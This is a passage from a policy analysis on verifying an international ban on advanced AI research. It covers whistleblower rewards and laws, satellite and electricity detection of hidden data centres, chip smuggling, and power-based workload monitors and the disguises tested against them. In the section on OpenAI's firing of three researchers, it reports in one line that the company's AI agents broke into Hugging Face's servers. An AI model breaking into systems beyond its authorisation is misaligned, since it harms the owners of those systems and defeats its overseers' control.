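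A laboratory could send impostors or leave out the people who knew too much. Inspectors could check names against publications and social media, and test whether the people sent knew what their supposed jobs required. The impostors would also become potential informants. Coverage would be less complete at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, because sending all of its roughly 100,000 employees would be impractical.

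Many employees see only a small part of a project and may not realise that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues propose letting them check their employer's declarations against what they know. An engineer who knows nothing about a banned experiment might still notice that the declared use of a cluster was wrong. The laboratory would load the relevant declarations onto a computer, and an employee would read them while representatives of both sides sat where they could not see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors would receive only a hash of these declarations, to make sure the laboratory had not filed a different version elsewhere.

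This clever arrangement limits how much an informant can reveal. The two sides could agree in advance which subjects whistleblowers may discuss and exclude any transfer of models, data or code. But it requires governments to let their scientists talk privately to foreigners, which the Soviet Union would probably have resisted.

Informants also need protection after they report. Domestic laws can prohibit dismissal and other retaliation. For informants who flee abroad, Scher suggests asylum that extends to their families, because a government can punish relatives who stay behind. Leaders can also encourage disclosure. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their replies, later nicknamed the "Family Jewels", filled almost 700 pages and described break-ins and surveillance of journalists. Employees of secretive organisations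 can evidently disclose a lot when their leader asks, but someone running a covert project has no reason to ask.

### What rewards achieve

The usual model for paid whistleblowing is the SEC's program, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under SEC rules, an informant whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. Informants can stay anonymous if they act through a lawyer.

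The SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 whistleblowers by September 2023, according to its *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Annual payments vary widely. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm, gives totals of over $255 million for 47 people in fiscal 2024 and over $60 million for 48 people in fiscal 2025. These awards bring the total above $2.2 billion. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that awards more than doubled in fiscal 2026.

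A better test of the programme is whether money brings out information that would otherwise have stayed hidden, since large payments show only that the programme is busy. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

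They then compared healthcare with other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have a much better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but rewards may not explain all of it, because healthcare differs from other industries in many ways. The sample also can't include frauds that nobody discovered.

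In the same study, 82% of employees whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly, which helps explain why people hesitate.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared two groups of companies before and after the federal reward programme began. Companies in the first group already faced informants seeking rewards under state laws, because state pension funds owned their shares. Those in the second group were newly exposed, and Berger and Lee estimated that the programme cut their likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. This is stronger evidence than the healthcare comparison because both groups experienced the same economy and wider reforms. Researchers still observe only detected fraud, so they have to infer the rest.

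The financial model of paying informants a share of the fine does not fully suit AI research, because a covert state project would probably never pay a fine. Even in finance, the money available for awards can shrink. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, a continued decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). An AI programme would do better to promise fixed sums from a dedicated fund, as the US State Department does for information about terrorists.

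Those awards would have to be large. The average SEC award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a typical award might not cover the loss of that much equity.

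### Whistleblower law for AI companies

The laws and bills written for AI so far protect whistleblowers but do not pay them. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

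Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the informant every month and brief officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the informant has accused, as Tech Policy Press explains in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An employee who sues successfully can recover lawyers' fees. The law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so it offers little to an engineer in London or staff at a Taiwanese chip supplier.

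Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law and the danger fell short of catastrophe. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill is still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any proposal that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

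Sayidali and colleagues favour the federal wording because the worst AI risks are often not yet illegal. This is a good argument under current law, but it would matter less under a research ban, because the research itself would be illegal and ordinary protections for reporting illegal conduct would apply in many places. Without such a ban, SB 53 and the federal bill might both fail to protect an employee who reports that a laboratory has secretly found a far cheaper way to train models, unless the discovery also creates a specific danger.

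OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it is to apply whistleblower protections. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

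The researchers give a different account, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three also fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

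Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, but a company could also use those rules as a pretext to silence someone. SB 53 might not settle the matter either. In the text published by FindLaw, it protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not those who report to METR. A law that relied on outside evaluators would need to add them to the list, or employees would risk their jobs by answering an evaluator's questions too fully.

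### Where insiders fail

Whistleblowing works best against big projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person had an independent 1% chance per year of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 94% for a team of 287 and 8% for a team of eight, the number of authors on the paper that introduced the transformer.

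The 1% figure is invented, and the Soviet case suggests it could be far too high for a determined state. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees and kept its main secrets for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it had one senior defector per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 287 would have less than a 0.1% chance of a defection in a given year. Many Biopreparat employees didn't know the purpose of their work, and few could travel, so the rate for Western AI researchers should be higher, though nobody knows by how much. Rewards, asylum and private meetings might raise the rate, but a government running a secret project would choose loyal people, watch them closely and keep their families in the country.

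Even so, China was among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips in fiscal 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Although telling an American regulator about a company's accounts is much safer than exposing a state secret, these tips suggest that people in a closely watched society will respond to an offer from abroad.

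Whistleblower programmes attract useless reports as well as true ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and paid 48 people. These figures are only a rough guide to how many tips are useful, because an award usually follows a tip from years earlier and a useful tip may not qualify for money. One or two obsessive people can also overload the system. The SEC reported that two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received in fiscal 2024.

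Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that investigators had confirmed independently. That removes most of the profit from lying, but people can lie for other reasons. A rival company might want to burden a competitor with an investigation, and a government might make a false accusation to get inspectors into a foreign laboratory. The authorities should therefore check an unconfirmed tip discreetly before they search a building or name a suspect.

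Automation could leave no one to report a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI systems take over the engineering, some people will still be needed to give the orders, build the data centre and keep it running. Those workers could report a project that used thousands of chips. But an eight-chip cluster needs no construction crew, and its owner might be able to run it alone with a capable AI model.

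AI systems that do engineering work could possibly take the place of human whistleblowers if they were trained to refuse illegal research and report anyone who requests it. The owner could try to remove that training, but in a large organisation this would involve more human accomplices who might reveal it. The safeguard would be much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain in private.

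## Intelligence gathering and remote detection

A government can look for a foreign laboratory without the other state's permission. It can photograph the country from orbit, estimate electricity use, follow shipments and payments, intercept messages, recruit spies and read what scientists publish. Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, used without entering the other state.

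Scher ranks intelligence gathering just behind whistleblowers for finding covert projects. He also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Most remote tools therefore search for computers. They can show that somebody has the means to do restricted research, but rarely that the research is happening.

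### Satellite and thermal images

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise once an analyst knows where to look, because they have big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment with large fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel are sharp enough to show most of these features. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images, which show heat, as particularly promising for detecting concealed sites, because chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask.

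Images work best for checking claims about a known site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The structures were still nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

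An image can't show how many chips are in a building. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, but their range for Colossus was wide, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. An image also can't show what the chips are doing, because a hall full of chips training a forbidden model looks much like one running a chatbot.

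Finding an unknown site is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching permits and other documents when published images don't reveal a site's location. Epoch's catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the sites Epoch had identified held only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking for large sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports its warning that some below 100 MW may be too obscure to find. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can read private messages, so they can presumably find more.

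### How detection depends on size

Scher and colleagues rated the usefulness of each detection method at several cluster sizes for their draft treaty. They judged satellites and aircraft very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. These ratings are expert judgements without probabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, also found that larger sites are easier to detect from above, based on the outdoor equipment a site of each size would need.

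| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Outward signs | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time to reach the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large substations and power lines, cooling towers | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an oddly small building | Probable | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Uncertain | 12 days |
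| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a shipping container | Hard | 117 days |

The evidence for drawing the line near 10,000 is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source program, by Joshua Clymer, that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But searching a whole country is harder than recognising a data centre in a chosen picture, because even a low rate of false alarms would flag many factories by mistake.

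Deliberate concealment makes the estimates much less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They give no probability for a site at either end of that range.

The last column of the table shows that a site of 1,000 chips, which satellites might miss, could exceed the treaty's main training limit in less than two weeks. A site of 100 chips could do so in four months, and many of the innovations on Barnett's list needed far fewer than 100 chips.

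### Electricity records

Every chip needs power, so a government can also search electricity records, at least within its own borders. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated what American grid data could reveal about clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical households, so a home is an unlikely place to hide one.

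The cluster also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. The load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, measures this difference. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check, nearly all legitimate. A national model of commercial buildings suggests that only a handful would exceed 0.9.

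Electricity monitoring has already detected sites that use about this much power. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to look for gaps between the power entering each part of its network and the total on its customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as a 16-chip cluster. But a customer who pays for their electricity leaves no gap between the two readings, so the authorities would have to rely on the pattern of use.

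That pattern disappears if the cluster shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips this way, and asks how many random inspections would find at least one cluster. If there are N possible sites, k of them contain clusters, and inspectors visit n, the chance of success is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, finished within two years, would need about 131 of these clusters. About 2,650 visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they never overlook a cluster when they visit. This is feasible, since the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance, or about 40,000 in a less favourable scenario where small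 clusters are hidden inside very large businesses.

The method works much less well against research. Detecting a single 16-chip cluster used only for experiments would require about 112,000 visits a year by the same formula. A training run just above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only two clusters, so random inspections would be almost as impractical against it. Parshall's method is promising against anyone training a frontier model across many small sites, but it offers little against a small research group.

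It also assumes that the government can trust the meters, so it can't be used against a hostile state. Abroad, analysts have to look for power lines and substations in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state might generate the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

### Purchases, messages and spies

Customs and financial records can reveal a project before it switches on any hardware. If a country suddenly imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, that is grounds for suspicion. Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities. Wasil and colleagues describe one such report that uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Scher would also use financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, which is useful for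 detecting a group that owns no hardware.

These records show who bought computing power, but little about the experiments. They also have large gaps, even leaving smuggling aside. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 62,500 clusters of 16.

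Intercepted messages and human sources can reveal the research itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while the project was still secret. A well-placed source in an AI laboratory could likewise expose a group that no satellite would find. But encryption protects messages, small teams can talk face to face, and sources sometimes lie. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both national intelligence and whistleblowers "unclear".

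### Reading published research

The least intrusive form of intelligence gathering is reading what researchers publish, which doesn't involve accusing anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) systematically collects scientific papers to help check that civilian nuclear programmes aren't hiding military ones. Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. It would mainly catch people who defy a ban openly.

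A sudden lack of publications can also be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This method would work less well on AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. A legal ban on publishing restricted work would weaken it further, because a lack of papers would then be normal.

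### Iran's hidden enrichment plants

Iran's nuclear programme shows how several weak sources can combine into a strong case. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, published commercial satellite images of Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot enrichment plant that had more than 100 centrifuges but had not yet enriched any uranium. The underground halls beside it were meant for over 50,000 centrifuges.

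In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another Iranian enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier, apparently after realising that others knew. American officials said they had watched the site for several years using several kinds of intelligence. The plant, which had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, didn't start enriching uranium until late 2011, more than two years after the announcement. Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a case in which the IAEA benefited from satellite images and documents supplied by governments.

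The success was incomplete. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. Iran had tested some with uranium gas at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and admitted this only after inspectors had taken samples there. Foreign agencies may have known more than they said, but according to the public record, outsiders found the factories before they opened and learned years late about the workshop, which is much more like a small AI laboratory.

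### Iraq, missed and then falsely accused

Intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq twice, first underestimating its weapons programmes and later overestimating them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993) records that American planners began the war with two nuclear targets on their list. Inspectors later found more than 20 nuclear sites.

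In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) concluded that the American intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

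Almost every kind of source contributed to the mistake:

- **Purchases.** Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets, and were right.
- **Human sources.** An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. American agencies relied on secondhand reports of what he had said, and in 2011 he admitted inventing the story.
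- **Satellite images.** Analysts saw more and more tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites. The commission found that the apparent increase may have come from satellites photographing the sites more often.
- **Intercepts.** American agencies overheard one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the expression "nerve agents" from radio instructions. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Woods, Lacey and Murray concluded from captured records and interviews that Iraq had been trying to comply with UN demands.

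The intercept should worry anyone planning to enforce a research ban, because compliance could sound like destroying evidence to somebody listening in. When a ban takes effect, honest laboratories will delete code, cancel experiments and tell staff to stop discussing certain topics. Analysts were also inclined to read Iraqi behaviour as deception because they had missed the earlier programme. Before the invasion, IAEA inspectors who had returned to Iraq reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme, which is a good argument for sending someone to look before acting on remote evidence.

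### Cheap between states, intrusive for individuals

Arms treaties protect national technical means of verification because the superpowers wanted limits on their weapons but could not agree to let inspectors move freely through each other's territory. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Blinding a satellite therefore violated the treaty, whether or not it hid another violation. Later agreements, including New START, kept the protection. New START's on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026, but each side could still watch the other from space during that time.

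Scher and colleagues copy both promises into their draft, but they would probably be less useful for monitoring AI than they were for monitoring missiles. The 1972 treaty didn't require either side to change its normal construction practices, and missile silos were visible anyway. AI researchers normally work indoors on encrypted networks, so a covert laboratory could look ordinary without taking any unusual steps.

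Intelligence gathering still causes little political difficulty between states, which already spy on one another. A government can start without negotiating access or admitting what it is doing. The draft treaty doesn't oblige members to gather intelligence because Scher and colleagues expect them to do it in their own interest. Using the results in public is harder. A government that accuses a rival has to expose its sources or ask others to trust it, and Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of third-party verification among the main disadvantages of this tool.

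Monitoring can seriously harm the people being watched, who haven't consented, may never find out, and can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Scher warns that governments could misuse it for political repression. Even routine data can lead to a police visit. Sacramento's public electricity utility gave police lists of customers who used unusually large amounts of power, to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed a lawsuit, and in November 2025 a California court ruled that the programme violated state privacy law.

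A search for AI chips could avoid some of that harm. By Parshall's figures, a 16-chip cluster uses about seven times the power that put a Sacramento customer on the list, so the authorities could examine only commercial meters. Reading researchers' messages is much harder to limit this way, because an agency usually has to read a conversation to learn that it was innocent.

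## Monitoring chips, code and AI workloads

A government that knows where a laboratory keeps its chips can check how the laboratory uses them. The technical tools for this differ mainly in how much information they access. A chip register contains little more than serial numbers and addresses, while an automated code reviewer has access to a laboratory's most valuable secrets. All of these tools work best on declared organisations, because a covert project with hidden chips would mostly escape them unless it also needed a monitored data centre.

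Researchers have published very few cost estimates in dollars, so the table describes kinds of expense.

| Tool | What it reads | Readiness | Main costs | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Number, type and location of chips | Inspections possible now; secure remote checks are not | Inspectors and cameras, or tamper-proofing | Size and location of computing sites |
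| Monitoring chip design and fabrication | Chip designs and factory orders | Few companies to deal with, but no working scheme | Expert reviewers, delays to new chips | Chip designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use over time | Prototypes | Sensors, physical security, checking alarms | Broad type of work |
| Bandwidth limits | Traffic leaving a group of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Less flexible data centres | Very little |
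| Re-running declared training | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Research stage | Extra computing, a data centre that both sides trust | Whatever the inspectors re-run |
| AI review of code and requests | Code, logs, prompts and answers | Commercial tools exist, but outsiders can't confirm their use | Computing, human follow-up | Algorithms and users' conversations |
| Capability evaluations | A model's answers to tests | Usable now as weak evidence | Skilled testers | What unreleased models can do |
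| Approved-model lists | Identity of each model | Not ready | New hardware, delays to new models | Which models run where |

### What sixteen chips can do

Whether a tool is useful depends heavily on the size of the job that inspectors want to catch. The MIRI treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit precision, a number format that gives up accuracy for speed. Training rarely keeps a chip fully busy, so assume 50% utilisation. A job of C operations on N chips then takes this many seconds:

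t = C / (N × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5)

Sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, they take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval, and about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. The last column below applies the same speed per chip to a declared cluster of 1,000 H100s.

| Job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Share of a month's work for 1,000 H100s |
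|---|---|---|---|
| Research behind the transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes | 0.002% |
| Typical innovation on Barnett's list | 10^21 | 17.5 hours | 0.04% |
| Training that needs approval | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 0.4% |
| Banned training | 10^24 | 2 years | 39% |

Even crude bookkeeping would be enough to detect the banned run on the 1,000-chip cluster, because more than a third of the month's computing would be unaccounted for. But 25 typical research projects a month could go undetected on that cluster even if records were accurate to within 1%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1% error in the monthly records would amount to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide two banned training runs.

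### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because one training run could be split across several smaller sites. The chip supply chain is also unusually narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Authorities could register each chip at the factory, then use inspectors and cameras to check that it stayed at its declared site. This requires physical access but no new technology.

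A chip could also prove its location remotely. Several servers would send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can only make it look further away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

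The same narrow supply chain would help enforce a ban on research into better AI chips. Scher suggests working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell chip design software, and with the few manufacturers able to make these chips. Manufacturers already learn a lot about their customers' designs, and independent laboratories can take finished chips apart to see whether performance has improved. These checks would expose valuable commercial secrets, but only to a few specialists. They would not prevent the development of better algorithms that run on old chips.

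American export controls are the best real test of chip tracking so far. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Both estimates share the weakness of extrapolating from known cases.

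Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ordinary errors in trade data could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

Prosecutors have brought some very large smuggling cases. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with illegally diverting servers to China. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that he and two others allegedly sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia and arranged for them to reach Chinese customers. The chips and servers allegedly smuggled were worth $2.5 billion, according to Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers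 to China* (2026). In October police arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling over $300 million in servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). These are accusations, but they suggest smugglers could move huge quantities before anyone stopped them.

A company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's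 speed by the bit length of its numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to reach the treaty's 10^24 limit in about 15 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule intended to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The rule counts linked data centres together and requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for American companies. It is too early to know whether the rule works.

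The smuggling record is discouraging, but tracking chips may be easier under a treaty. China has little reason to help enforce American export rules, whereas a treaty would require each government to account for its own chips. The authorities would still have to find the chips that had already disappeared. By Epoch's central estimate, there are enough of these for about 41,000 clusters of 16 chips each.

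### Watching chips from outside

Sensors can distinguish broad types of work, such as training a model and running a finished one, because they involve different computations. Running a finished model takes only forward passes, which turn inputs into outputs. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to improve the model, and then an update to the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training repeats this cycle, which leaves a pattern in the chip's power use.

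Nvidia chips already report readings such as temperature, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If a data centre ran 10,000 non-training jobs a month, inspectors would have about 300 false alarms to check.

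The researchers then tried to fool the classifier, inventing 20 families of disguise over five rounds and improving it in response. When tested on a family it hadn't been trained on, the classifier still detected at least 90% of the AI training in 15 of the 20 families, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. The readings contain no code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the chips down. But a data centre's owner controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet.

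An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested. Under the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a test for the brief dip in power during a weight update. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The method is intrusive because somebody has to install the probes and stop the owner from interfering with them, probably by staying on site.

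Both methods learn from examples of forbidden work and may miss a disguise nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip doing only its permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

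That is an excellent result for one chip and one small model, but the method might be hard to use at scale. One false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip would mean about 114 an hour across 1,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms, since a large training run would set off hundreds at once, but they could then easily miss an experiment on one or two chips. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. Leaving out a legitimate task causes constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious, but if the recording includes forbidden work, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

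A power meter on a whole building is much less intrusive. In large training runs, the chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that checks for this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of innocent cases. The best disguise tested escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the meter could still detect at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a banned 12-day run on 1,000 H100s would take 23 to 43 days.

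The detection method has been simulated but not tested at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would trigger it. It also isn't designed to detect small experiments. The simulated site always runs four small training jobs, each using about 1.25% of the AI workload's peak power, even when the site counts as innocent. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a job of that size could complete a typical innovation from Barnett's list in a little over two hours.

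Measuring the total amount of computing from power is harder than detecting the rhythm. The same researchers worked out how much hidden computing an electricity bill could conceal in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. If the energy limit is the one that matters, the most hidden work H that could escape notice is:

H = [(r_high − r_low) × D + S] / r_hidden

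D is the number of declared operations, each of which could plausibly use anywhere from r_low to r_high energy. S is the uncertainty about the energy used by cooling and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. If each declared operation could use between 1 and 1.4 units, each hidden one used 1 unit, and the overheads were known exactly, the owner could hide 40% as many operations as it declared.

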